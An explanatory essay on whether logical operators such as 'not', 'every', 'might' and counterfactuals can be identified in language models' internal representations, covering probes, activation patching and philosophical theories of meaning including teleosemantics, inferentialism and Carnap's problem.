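# Which Semantic Constructions Can Be Interpreted in the Internal Representations of AI Models

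## What does it take for a state inside a model to mean something?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI system between its input and its output. Much of it concerns large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of its findings are that a particular internal state represents a particular thing, such as a city, the gender of a noun or the truth of a statement. But language also contains words like "not", "every", "if" and "might", which don't name anything one could point at but change what a whole sentence means. To decide whether anything inside a model represents these words, we first need to know what it takes for an internal state to represent anything.

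### Activations, probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module brings in information from other token positions, and a second module, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both add their results to a running total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the rule (leaving out some rescaling) as

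h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the running total after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ is the total once attention has made its contribution but the MLP has not. From the last layer's numbers the model computes a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token. Mathematically it is a vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Since attention mixes positions, the activation at the end of a sentence can depend on a "not" near its beginning.

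A single entry in the list, or "neuron", usually does not correspond to one concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers found single neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore tend to look for directions in the space, which involve many entries at once. The assumption that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues list counterexamples to it and regard it as an approximation that holds in some settings.

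A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read some property off a model's activations. Suppose activations had only three entries and the property were past tense. The researcher uses labelled sentences to fit a direction, say (1, 2, −1), and a threshold, say 1. "The key lay in the chest" produces the activation (2, 1, 0.5). Its dot product with the direction is 2×1 + 1×2 + 0.5×(−1) = 3.5, which is above the threshold, so the probe labels the sentence as past. "The key lies in the chest" produces (1, −1, 0.5), whose dot product is 1 − 2 − 0.5 = −1.5, so the probe labels it as not past. The researcher then tests the probe on sentences that were not used to fit it. Real probes work the same way on activations that have far more entries. Because the probe is not part of the model, its success does not show whether the model uses the property that the probe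 reads.

Finding that out requires intervening, which means changing an activation and observing what changes downstream, especially in the output. One can remove the activation's component along a direction or add a multiple of the direction. In the toy case, adding half of (1, 2, −1) to the second activation gives (1.5, 0, 0), whose dot product with the direction is 1.5, so the probe now labels the present-tense sentence as past. One then checks whether the model also continues the text in the past tense.

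Probing requires the researcher to name the property beforehand. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a small additional network with an encoder, which turns an activation h into a much longer list z, and a decoder D, which rebuilds h from z. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Each nonzero entry contributes its own direction to the reconstruction. A researcher then reads the texts on which an entry is large and gives it a label, which is a hypothesis. An entry that is large on "not", "never" and "without" might stand for negation, or for a class of words that occur in similar places.

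### One sentence and its variants

The sentence "Not every key is in the chest" expresses a proposition, something that can be true or false and that someone can believe, suppose or deny. Its truth condition is what the world must be like for it to be true. Here, at least one key must be outside the chest. The proposition's truth value, true or false, depends on where the keys actually are.

"Not" and "every" are operators. They make new statements out of other statements or out of predicates such as "is in the chest". An operator's scope is the part of the sentence to which it applies. In "Not every key is in the chest", the scope of "not" is the whole of "every key is in the chest". In "Every key is not in the chest", read strictly, "not" applies only to "is in the chest", and the sentence says of each key that it is elsewhere. (English speakers often use the second sentence to mean the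 first, which makes it a poor test item unless the experimenter fixes the reading.) With three keys the difference looks like this:

| Statement | All three keys in the chest | Two in, one on the table | None in the chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every key is in the chest | true | false | false |
| Not every key is in the chest | false | true | true |
| Every key is not in the chest (strict reading) | false | false | true |

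The last two statements differ in truth value only in the middle situation, so an experimenter who always put either all or none of the keys in the chest could not discover which scope a model had given to "not".

The example also shows why a list of the concepts active in a model would not be enough, since the last two statements in the table contain the same words but differ in meaning. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers points out that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". He argues that interpretability has to identify propositions and the attitudes a system takes to them, such as belief or supposition. He describes one standard view on which propositions are structures built out of concepts, and another on which a proposition is the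 set of possible worlds in which it is true. On the possible-worlds view, "Not every key is in the chest" and "At least one key is outside the chest" express the same proposition, although only the first contains "not".

### Why carrying information is not enough

Machine-learning researchers often call any internal state of a network a "representation". *Use and usability* (2026) puts this usage at the bottom of a scale of concepts of representation. In this sense, a state represents whatever it carries information about, whether or not the information affects behaviour, so a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age though no cognitive system is involved.

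Information here has an exact meaning. The mutual information between a state R and a feature Z is

I(R; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | R)

where H(Z) measures the uncertainty about Z, and H(Z | R) the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R. If half the sentences in a collection contain "not", the uncertainty about whether a given sentence contains it is one bit. An activation that settles the matter carries that whole bit. But if every negated sentence in the collection is one word longer than its partner, and the partners are all of equal length, then a count of the words carries the whole bit too, and nobody would say that a word count means "not".

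This is a serious difficulty for language models, because a network computes its activations from the input and they carry information about many of the input's properties. In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025) illustrates the problem with a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. The map represents the streets because people use that information to navigate, and nobody uses the information about ink. Philosophers disagree about what more is needed to fix a state's content. In causal theories, content depends on what causes the state, and in inferential-role theories, it depends on the inferences the state takes part in. Experimenters need a criterion they can test while this disagreement remains unsettled.

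### Harding's three conditions

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), by the Stanford philosopher Jacqueline Harding, provides the most explicit test. Under this test, a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. Harding also describes how to test each condition experimentally.

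A state can be tested for information about a property by training a probe to predict the property from the state. If the probe has low error on new data, the mutual information between the state and the property is guaranteed to be above some level.

To test for use, the researcher makes the property harder to read from the activation while leaving everything else as readable as before. If the system's output then gets worse, the system was using the information. Such a change is hard to isolate because the same activation carries information about many things. Harding imagines a model that has to fill the gap in "The man with the children … at us" with "waves" or "wave". A researcher blurs the information about which nouns are singular, and the model starts to waver between the two verbs. This could be because the model was using that information, but the change may also have scrambled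 its information about the sentence's grammatical structure, which could have caused the wavering instead. A second difficulty is that nobody knows how the later layers read an activation. Harding therefore asks for interventions that work against every probe that could plausibly resemble their way of reading it, but she leaves open which probes those are.

To test for misrepresentation, a researcher corrects the activation and checks whether the model's behavior improves. Suppose a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and the hypothesis is that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, shifting the activation until probes classify the word as a noun, with other properties held fixed, should make the model more likely to judge the sentence grammatical. This is only a thought experiment, but it shows how misrepresenting a part of speech differs from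 not representing it at all, since a model with no information about parts of speech would have nothing to correct.

Harding presents the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation and denies that they are necessary and sufficient. Interpretability researchers have taken them up. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) paraphrases them in causal terms: a representation results from features in the input, is a cause of the model's behaviour, and can be intervened on.

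Yetman proposes that a state means something if it meets four conditions: it carries information about a feature, the system can exploit this information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman takes no stand on whether these conditions are necessary. The second condition requires that the system can use the information in a way that fits its content, so someone who can use a map only to soak up spilled milk does not meet it.

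The two accounts overlap a good deal, but Yetman objects to Harding on two points. The first is that Harding ties representation to a particular task, whereas a map of Toronto should help explain journeys between any two points in the city. Yetman seems to be right about operators. A state that stands for "not" should matter in any task that involves negation, whether the model is answering questions, following instructions or sorting statements into true and false, so a result from a single task is weak evidence that a state has this meaning.

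His other objection is to the misrepresentation condition. A map that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly will serve a driver who keeps to the highways, so errors in a representation need not lead to failure. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks misrepresentation alone explains failure. It is a weaker objection to the condition itself, which requires only that error be possible, and the map does contain errors. The condition is hard to give up for claims about truth, because if a state marks statements as true, it must be possible for it to mark a false statement as true.

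### Swapping activations to test an algorithm

Harding's tests each cover one property. To test a proposed algorithm whose internal steps depend on one another, researchers use interchange interventions, also known as activation patching. They run the model on one input and record an activation, then run it on a second input and replace the corresponding activation with the recorded one.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) works through a task from animal psychology. The input is two pairs of objects, and the task is to decide whether both pairs match or both pairs differ. A natural algorithm first computes B₁, which is 1 if the objects in the first pair match and 0 otherwise. It then computes B₂ the same way for the second pair, and answers "yes" if B₁ equals B₂.

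Suppose a researcher thinks that part of a network's activation stands for B₁. The first input has a matching pair followed by a non-matching one, so B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and the answer is "no". The second has a non-matching pair followed by a matching one, so B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1 and the answer is again "no". The researcher copies the supposed B₁ state from the first run into the second. Under the algorithm, B₁ and B₂ should now both be 1, and the answer should be "yes". Both original answers were "no", so copying over a finished answer could not produce a "yes". If the prediction holds across many pairs of inputs, the network's internal states cause its answers in the way the algorithm requires, at least for the inputs tried.

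Geiger and other colleagues had earlier studied a network that learned this task from examples. They looked for groups of neurons that behaved like B₁ and B₂ and found none, but they did find the two variables when they rotated the axes of a layer's activation space. This fits the idea that directions matter more than neurons. It also means that the result depends on which redescriptions of the activations a researcher allows.

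Geiger and colleagues address a remaining puzzle about error. If a network follows the algorithm except for one non-matching pair, which it treats as matching, we could say that it implements the algorithm and misrepresents that pair, or that it perfectly implements a slightly different algorithm and misrepresents nothing. They suggest that a simpler algorithm may be the better explanation even if it fits slightly worse, or that the wider system may treat the odd answer as an error and tend to correct it. The same choice arises for a model that answers questions about "not every" as if the words were "none of the". We could say that it gets "not every" wrong, or that it has a different operator and gets that one right.

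### Four kinds of evidence, with "not" as the example

Harding's conditions apply to any property of an input, which makes them too coarse for operators such as negation. Containing the word "not" is a property of a sentence, and so is being true, but neither is the operation of negation, which turns one statement into another. We therefore need to distinguish four kinds of evidence and name each one.

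*Detection of the word* is evidence that activations reveal which operator occurs in the input. For example, a probe may distinguish "The key is not in the chest" from "The key is in the chest". Such evidence is easy to obtain, because the model receives "not" as a token and only has to carry some trace of it forward. The same probe would put "Not every key is in the chest" and "Every key is not in the chest" in the same class.

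*Detection of the value* is evidence that activations reveal whether the whole statement is true. High average accuracy can be misleading here. Suppose a story places some objects in the chest, and a probe responds only to whether the object and place named in a statement go together in the story. The probe will classify every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. On a test set of 900 affirmative and 100 negated statements, it scores 90 per cent without detecting negation at all. Even a probe that classifies negated statements correctly may do so only because the sentences are familiar. "Whales are not fish" is common enough that a model could have stored the whole sentence as true, without applying "not" to anything.

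*Evidence of use* is evidence that changing the state changes behaviour as the proposed meaning predicts. Suppose the input is "The key is not in the chest", and a researcher erases the state thought to carry the negation. When asked whether the key is in the chest, the model should switch from "no" to "yes". But this could also happen if the intervention just made the model more inclined to say "yes". So the researcher should also ask whether the key is missing from the chest. The answer should switch from "yes" to "no", which a general bias towards "yes" would not explain.

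These kinds of evidence don't always build on one another. For example, erasing a model's internal trace of the word "not" might change its answers exactly as predicted, even if no probe can find a truth value for the whole statement in that model.

*Evidence of composition* is the most demanding kind. It must show that one internal operation combines the states for the parts into the state for the whole, across many contents and with the right scope. This corresponds to what the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn in 1988 called systematicity, the intrinsic connection between the ability to understand some sentences and the ability to understand certain others. Potts (2022), in *Inducing Interpretable Causal Structures in Neural Networks*, illustrates it with "Sandy loves the puppy" and "The puppy loves Sandy". To test "not", a researcher might copy the supposed negation state from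 the model's run on "The lamp is not lit" into its run on "The key is in the chest", and check whether the model then behaves as if the key were elsewhere. This would have to work for subjects as different as lamps, keys, whales and prime numbers, and a second "not" would have to undo the first.

A model could show use and still fail here. It might have learned individual pairs, such as "not open" with "closed" and "not alive" with "dead", and be unable to interpret "not in the chest", because "in the chest" has no ready-made opposite. Or it might handle "not" correctly in every short sentence of this sort but misread "Not every key is in the chest" as saying that the chest holds no keys. If two keys were in the chest and one was on the table, it would then judge that sentence false when it is true.

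## Why are "not", "all" and "would have" hard for theories of meaning based on causes or functions?

The tests described so far can show that a state carries information about something and that the model uses this information, but they don't explain why the state means that thing rather than something closely related. Philosophers have studied this problem mostly with words like "dog", and their main theories explain meaning by what causes a state or by what the state is for. Both kinds of theory are hard to apply to operators such as "not", because negation, unlike a dog, can't affect the people who think about it.

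### Causes, functions and the word "dog"

On the simplest causal theory, a symbol in someone's mind means *dog* because dogs cause it to occur. The philosopher Dennis Stampe revived interest in this idea in 1977. But other things cause the symbol too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists foxes in poor light, a dose of LSD, the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and the pattern a dog casts on the retina. If the symbol means whatever causes it, it means something like *dog or fox in poor light*, and a person who takes a fox for a dog has made no mistake. Jerry Fodor pressed this objection, known as the disjunction problem, in 1984.

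Fred Dretske based his theory of content on information. He held that a state carries the information that p if, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability of p is 1. A mental symbol X comes to mean *dog* during a learning period in which a teacher makes sure that only dogs trigger it. If a fox triggers X afterwards, that is an error. Fodor objected that a fox would also have triggered X just before the end of the learning period, had one appeared, so the pupil might equally have learned *dog or fox*. Dretske can't reply that the teacher had dogs in mind, because the teacher's intentions also have content, which the theory has to explain.

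According to Fodor's own proposal, asymmetric dependence, X means *dog* if it is a law that dogs cause X and anything else that causes X does so only because dogs do. If dogs stopped triggering X, foxes would stop too, but if foxes stopped, dogs would still trigger it. The dependence must also hold at a single time. Otherwise a dog's salivation would mean *food*, since a bell triggers it only because food once did. Critics have pointed out that an electrode in the brain could trigger X whether or not dogs do. They also ask why the foxes' effect on X should depend on the dogs' effect, unless X already means *dog*.

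Ruth Millikan and David Papineau explain meaning in terms of biological function, an approach known as teleosemantics. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives the example of vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear the eagle call look up. Looking up helps them only if there is an eagle, so the call means *eagle*, even if clouds and aeroplanes often set it off. More generally, if a system responds to a state R with behaviour B, and the system's biological purpose is to achieve an end E, then R represents C, the condition under which B will achieve E. The same account applies inside a single animal, where the visual system produces a state and the system that controls movement responds to it.

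This avoids the disjunction problem by looking at what R leads to rather than what causes it. A rabbit's brain state that makes it freeze can mean *dog* even though stuffed dogs trigger it too, because freezing in front of a stuffed dog does the rabbit no good. Critics reply that the content *predator with such and such features* would explain the rabbit's survival just as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have not agreed on how to separate the causes that fix a symbol's content from its other causes.

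### Negation, absences and "all"

The negation function takes true to false and false to true. It is an abstract object, like the number seven, and abstract objects don't cause anything. Causal theorists usually reply that their conditions are sufficient for meaning but not necessary, so a symbol for something abstract may get its meaning in another way. This is consistent, but it greatly limits what the theory explains. Causal theorists generally assume that thoughts consist of symbols that combine much as words do in a sentence. If the theory leaves out "not", it can explain how someone thinks of the key and the chest, but not the difference between thinking that the key is in the chest and thinking that it isn't.

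A more ordinary cause, such as the key's absence from the chest, could at most explain the whole thought "The key is not in the chest", and philosophers disagree about whether absences can be causes at all. It wouldn't explain "not", which also occurs in thoughts about lamps, whales and prime numbers. The missing key and the whale's not being a fish have nothing relevant in common except that in each case the statement without "not" is false. So the common cause would have to be the falsity of a statement. But a statement needs a truth condition before it can be false, and its falsity doesn't act on anyone's senses the way a dog does. People also use "not" when nothing is absent. Someone can wonder what to do if the key is not in the chest while the key is in fact there.

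Teleosemantics handles absences better. In a thought experiment by Paul Pietroski, imaginary creatures called kimu have only one predator, the snorf, which hunt at dawn and are bad at climbing hills. A mutation makes some kimu notice red things and move towards them, so they climb hills to watch the sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf. Pietroski thinks the new state obviously means *red*. But approaching red things helps the kimu only when it takes them away from the snorf, so on Papineau's theory the state means something like *free of snorf*. Papineau accepts this, as long as the state has no other use.

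If Papineau is right, a state can represent an absence, but this doesn't give the kimu a symbol for negation. In the story, they have no state that means *snorf* and could be combined with another that means *not*, and nothing suggests that they could also represent a place as free of fruit. The theory assigns a content to the signal as a whole, whereas "not" has to make the same contribution to many different representations.

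"All" raises a related difficulty. Suppose there are three keys, and all of them are in the chest. Each key can cause someone to see it there. But "Every key is in the chest" is true only if there is no fourth key somewhere else, and the three keys would look the same if a fourth were under the bed. Bertrand Russell argued in his 1918 lectures on logical atomism that a general statement doesn't follow from a list of particular facts, however long, until one adds that the list is complete. Its completeness is not another key that someone could see, and it depends on everything there is, including things too far away to affect the speaker.

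Teleosemantics has trouble explaining what "every" means because thoughts containing the word can have different functions. It might explain "Every key is in the chest" as a whole by saying that the thought's function is to make someone stop searching, which is useful only if nothing is left to find. But "Not every key is in the chest" should make someone go on searching, and "If every key is in the chest, we can leave" by itself does neither.

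### What might be and what would have been

Logicians usually state the truth conditions of "must" and "might" with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Each world has certain worlds accessible from it:

- "It must be that p" is true at a world w if p is true at every world accessible from w.
- "It might be that p" is true at w if p is true at some world accessible from w.

The accessible worlds may be those compatible with what the speaker knows, with the laws of nature or with a set of rules, depending on the kind of possibility. If a speaker has no idea where the key is, "The key might be in the chest" is true even when the key is on the table. On this account, the sentence is true partly because of a world in which the key is in the chest, and that world never comes about. David Lewis believed that other possible worlds are as real as ours but have no causal contact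 with it, so even on his view that world could not provide the cause that a causal theory of meaning needs.

The same difficulty arises for unicorns, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two proposed solutions. One is that there could be a law linking unicorns to the symbol "unicorn" even though there are no unicorns. The other is to build the idea of a unicorn from the ideas of a horse and a horn, ideas that real horses and horns can cause. The second solution also explains how someone can think of a key being in a chest when it isn't, because keys and chests are familiar. It doesn't explain "might", which expresses how this combination relates to the way things are.

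Papineau restricts his theory to representations that present something as being the case. He sets aside conjectures, hopes and fears, which concern what might be the case, and suggests that an account of them could come later. His example of monkey alarm calls shows why that may be difficult. Suppose most eagle calls are false alarms. Papineau says the call still means *eagle*, because looking up helps the monkeys only when an eagle is there. A call that meant *there might be an eagle* would also make monkeys look up, and would help them on exactly the same occasions. Papineau's method would therefore give it the same meaning, *eagle*, even though it is usually true and the eagle call is usually false.

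Hlobil (2022), in *Teleo-Inferentialism*, lists merely possible things, along with democracy, complex numbers and god, among the contents that teleosemantics has trouble explaining. If beliefs about these things have to be true to fulfil their function, then the facts that make them true must affect whether people's actions succeed. It isn't clear how facts about things that never exist could do this.

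Counterfactuals, such as "If the match had been struck, it would have lit", add another problem, because someone has to choose which alternatives to the actual situation count. In 1947 Nelson Goodman pointed out that striking a match doesn't guarantee a flame unless the match is dry and there is oxygen, so we have to hold these facts fixed when we suppose that somebody struck it. But we can't also hold fixed the fact that the match did not light, because then we could conclude that the match would have been wet. Goodman wanted to keep only the facts that would still have been true if someone had struck the match, but we need another counterfactual to say which facts those are.

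Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) replaced the list of facts with a ranking of worlds by their similarity to the actual one. For Stalnaker, "If A had been so, C would have been so" is true if C is true in the most similar world where A is true. Lewis allows for ties, so he counts the conditional as true if some world where A and C are both true is more similar to the actual world than any world where A is true and C is false. He also counts it as true if A is impossible. The two accounts differ about a fair coin that nobody tossed. On Lewis's account, "It would have come up heads" and "It would have come up tails" are both false, because neither kind of world is more similar to the actual one. On Stalnaker's account, one of the two must be true, although there may be nothing that determines which.

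Similarity also depends on what we care about. Quine's example was Julius Caesar commanding an army in the Korean War. If we keep Caesar's ruthlessness and the weapons of 1950, he would have used the atom bomb, and if we keep his knowledge of warfare, he would have used catapults. A causal theory would have to explain why someone's "would have" uses one ranking of possible worlds rather than the other. Merely possible worlds cause nothing, and the events that do occur are the same on either ranking. Fodor's theory of "dog" already needs counterfactuals, because it depends on whether foxes would still trigger X if dogs no longer did, but it doesn't explain how a thinker could come to represent such a fact.

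### Meaning from rules of inference

Inferential-role theories seem much better suited to operators. On these theories, someone means *and* by a symbol if they use it according to these rules:

- From p and q, infer "p and q".
- From "p and q", infer p.
- From "p and q", infer q.

The rules don't mention anything in the world that must cause the symbol, and they apply equally well to statements about keys and about prime numbers. *On the Sense and Reference of a Logical Constant* (Hodes, 2004) develops a view of this kind. It holds that someone understands a logical word if they are disposed to feel compelled to accept certain conclusions once they accept the premises, without further reasoning and because the inference is an instance of the rule. A language model may not feel compelled, but researchers can look for something similar by checking whether making the model treat the premises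 as true also makes it treat the conclusion as true, including for unfamiliar premises.

But not every set of rules gives a symbol a meaning. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior invented the connective "tonk", which has two rules:

- From p, infer "p tonk q".
- From "p tonk q", infer q.

From "The key is in the chest", the first rule lets us infer "The key is in the chest tonk the moon is made of cheese", and from that the second lets us infer that the moon is made of cheese. Anyone who adopted "tonk" could infer any statement from any other. Trying to write a truth table also shows what is wrong, because no truth function satisfies both rules. If p is true and q is false, the first rule requires "p tonk q" to be true, since it follows from a truth, and the second requires it to be false, since a falsehood follows from it.

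Nuel Belnap proposed in 1962 that the rules for a new word must not let anyone derive new conclusions that don't contain the word. The rules for "and" pass this test, but the rules for "tonk" fail it. Hodes likewise thinks rules must meet certain conditions to constitute the sense of a logical word, and he says some would call "tonk" defective and others meaningless. He also thinks a word's sense needs further constraints to settle its semantic value (for a connective, what it contributes to the truth or falsity of a sentence).

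### Carnap's problem

A result Rudolf Carnap published in 1943 shows why even the rules of classical logic need such constraints. Suppose we count theorems of classical logic as true and all other sentences as false. Every valid argument still preserves truth, because whatever follows from theorems is also a theorem. Let p be "The key is in the chest". We can't work out where the key is from logic alone, so neither p nor "not p" is a theorem, and both count as false. But "p or not p" is a theorem, so it counts as true even though both its parts count as false.

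| Statement | Ordinary reading, key in chest | Ordinary reading, key elsewhere | Carnap's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | true | false | false |
| not p | false | true | false |
| p or not p | true | true | true |
| p and not p | false | false | false |

In the last column, "not" turns a false sentence into another false sentence, and "or" makes a true sentence from two false ones. Neither has its usual meaning, although every rule of inference still holds. Only "and" is unaffected, because its rules fix its whole truth table. The first rule guarantees that "p and q" is true whenever both parts are, and the other two guarantee that it is true only then. The rules for "or" guarantee that "p or q" is true if at least one part is, but not that it is false if both parts are false.

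Carnap also found a simpler deviant reading, on which every sentence is true. No argument can then lead from a true sentence to a false one, because no sentence is false. Adding "not" to a true sentence gives another true sentence.

The reading in the table is less exotic than it looks. We can replace logic with any consistent body of information and count as true whatever follows from it. A detective who knows only that the key is in the chest or on the table would then count that statement as true and each half of it as false. This would be a poor account of truth but a good account of what the detective has established. A state inside a language model might similarly mark what the model's input has established, and a researcher could mistake it for a mark of truth. (Some probing methods rule this out in advance by requiring a statement and its negation to get opposite values.)

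One repair is to add rules for rejecting statements to the rules for accepting them. If we reject p, we may accept "not p", and the other way round. Carnap's reading breaks this rule because it makes both p and "not p" false. Another repair is to allow arguments with several conclusions, which are valid if the truth of the premises guarantees that at least one conclusion is true. From "p or q" we could then infer the pair of conclusions p, q. Carnap's reading breaks this rule too, because it makes "p or not p" true but p and "not p" both false.

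These repairs work for "not" and "or", but they may depend on the meanings they were supposed to explain. Knowing that at least one of several conclusions must be true seems to require understanding "or", and knowing how rejecting relates to accepting may require understanding "not". The logician Alonzo Church made a similar complaint about Carnap's own remedies, which he called "a concealed use of semantics".

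Bonnay and Westerståhl (2016), in *Compositionality Solves Carnap's Problem*, therefore restrict the readings instead of changing the rules. They require compositionality, which means that the value of an expression is determined by its parts and how they combine. Most work in semantics assumes this principle (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Compositionality*, 2004). If the only values are true and false, then "not" has to give the same result for every false sentence. On Carnap's reading it doesn't, because p and "p and not p" are both false, but "not p" is false while "not (p and not p)" is a theorem and so true.

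Given compositionality, the standard rules are enough to determine the meaning of "or". Suppose p and q are both false. Since they have the same truth value, "p or q" must have the same value as "p or p". But "p or p" implies p, so it can't be true when p is false, and "p or q" must be false too.

For "not" we also need to assume that at least one sentence is false, which excludes the reading on which every sentence is true. Every sentence follows from a contradiction, so contradictions must be false. The negation of a contradiction is a theorem and therefore true. So "not" turns at least one false sentence into a true one, and by compositionality it does the same to every false sentence. A sentence and its negation also can't both be true, because together they would entail every sentence, including the false one.

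For quantifiers, Bonnay and Westerståhl also assume that the meaning of a logical word stays the same however we swap the objects in the world for one another. Without this assumption, "every" could mean "everything in Europe" and "some" could mean "something in Europe". If all the names in the language stood for things in Europe, nobody could detect this from the inferences people make, since anyone who accepted "Everything is F" could still infer of each named thing that it is F. The assumption rules out "everything in Europe" because swapping Paris for Tokyo would change what it covers. *Carnap's Problem, Definability and Compositionality* (del Valle-Inclán, 2024) raises problems for this solution and proposes a modified version.

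Bonnay and Westerståhl defend compositionality as the best explanation of how anyone can learn a language with indefinitely many sentences. Compositionality is a reasonable assumption about the meaning of "not" in English, but researchers have to find out whether it holds inside a language model. The model might draw every valid inference that anyone tests while its internal states follow something like the detective's reading. Ruling this out would require the evidence of composition described earlier.

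A physical system can contain an operation for "not" without any causal contact with the negation function. Cummins, in *Interpretational Semantics*, explains how by asking what makes an adding machine add. Numbers never touch the machine. It turns sequences of button presses into displays, and this counts as addition because there is a way of interpreting the presses and the displays as numbers on which the display always stands for the sum. In his notation, where g is what the machine does and I is the interpretation,

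g(x) = y if and only if +(I(x)) = I(y)

For negation, we would look for an operation g in the network, and an interpretation I of its states as true or false, such that g always takes a "true" state to a "false" state and vice versa. The match is informative only if it holds for many states. It also may not be unique, because if we swap the labels "true" and "false", the operation for "not" still works as "not", but an operation for "and" becomes one for "or".

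### Combining causes with rules

Since causes seem to explain the meaning of "dog" and rules the meaning of "and", many philosophers combine the two: causes fix the meanings of some symbols, and relations to other symbols fix the meanings of the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this as the natural next step for causal theorists who have narrowed their theory to some symbols.

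Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety, made a version of this idea well known in the field. In *Mixed Reference*, Yudkowsky (2012) says that sentences can refer to physical things through causal links, or to logical structures that axioms pin down, which he calls logical pinpointing. His example is the statement that multiplying the numbers of apples in two piles on a table, one of two and one of three, gives six. There is no group of six on the table, only five apples. But the statement isn't pure mathematics, because taking an apple away would make it false. Yudkowsky explains that causal links lead to the apples, the axioms of arithmetic determine what multiplication is, and the statement applies multiplication to the numbers of apples.

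Yudkowsky treats counterfactuals the same way, using a standard pair of sentences. Most people accept "If Lee Harvey Oswald didn't shoot John F. Kennedy, someone else did", because somebody certainly shot Kennedy. Most reject "If Lee Harvey Oswald hadn't shot John F. Kennedy, someone else would've", unless they believe in a conspiracy with a second gunman in reserve. To evaluate the second sentence, Yudkowsky starts with a causal model of the actual events, cuts Oswald's shot off from its causes, sets it to "did not happen" and recomputes everything that depends on it. In a model without a conspiracy, nobody else shoots. The causal model is true or false of the actual world and the recomputation is logic, so an unreal world doesn't have to affect anyone.

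This replaces the ranking of worlds with a procedure, which helps anyone looking for counterfactuals inside a machine. But someone still has to choose the alternatives by deciding which events the causal model contains and how finely to divide them. Carnap's problem also applies to logical pinpointing. If axioms and rules fix the meanings of "not" and "or" only together with compositionality, a system that has learned the rules may still lack those meanings.

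Hlobil combines the theories differently. He takes from the inferentialist Robert Brandom the idea that norms of inference fix content, and from Millikan the idea that norms come from biological functions. The theory appeals to norms because people make mistakes and are disposed to keep making them. Their dispositions alone therefore can't settle whether they are misusing an expression or using it with another meaning, as in the earlier example of "not every". Brandom says that social norms settle this, but critics complain that he never explains how such norms fit into the natural world. Hlobil answers that the norms arise because our innate capacities, like hearts, can work well or badly. It is unclear what the counterpart would be in a language model, though training is the obvious candidate.

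### Do Goldstein and Levinstein's arguments cover operators?

Goldstein and Levinstein make this comparison in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), as part of the broadest recent case that language models represent the world. They collect five conditions from different theories of representation, without choosing among the theories, and argue that language models meet all five: their internal states carry information about the world, cause behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and were produced by a process of selection.

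Much of Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers gave it no description of the board or the rules. Probes on its activations could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers changed the activations to correspond to a different board, the network's predicted moves changed accordingly. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite work on grammatical number, the locations of cities and the dates of events, and work showing that models reproduce the relations among colours and among compass directions.

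None of this evidence concerns an operator. The state for a blank square comes closest to negation, since a blank square is one without a piece on it. But like the kimu's state, it is a single state whose content is an absence, and nobody showed that it is made up of a state for "piece" and a state for "no". The studies of colour and direction concern relations between things in a space, and "not" doesn't have a position in such a space the way red and north do.

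Two other results bear more directly on composition. Researchers found that a network trained on modular addition (addition that starts again from zero at a fixed number, as on a clock) placed the inputs on a circle and added them there, and that it could add pairs of numbers it had not seen in training. The network carries out an abstract function internally, much as Cummins describes, though it learned only that one task. Researchers who traced the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, found that it answers some questions by combining separately stored facts. This shows that one fact can feed into another, which an operator such as "if" would also require, but it doesn't show that the model has a state for "if".

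Goldstein and Levinstein also describe an experiment in which GPT-4 read stories and judged whether an object counted as a mop or a pencil. The stories varied what the object was made for, its physical structure and how it was used. GPT-4's judgments resembled those of human subjects. The stories are counterfactual in that events differ between versions. But the experiment measured only the model's answers, so it is no evidence about which internal states, if any, stand for "would have".

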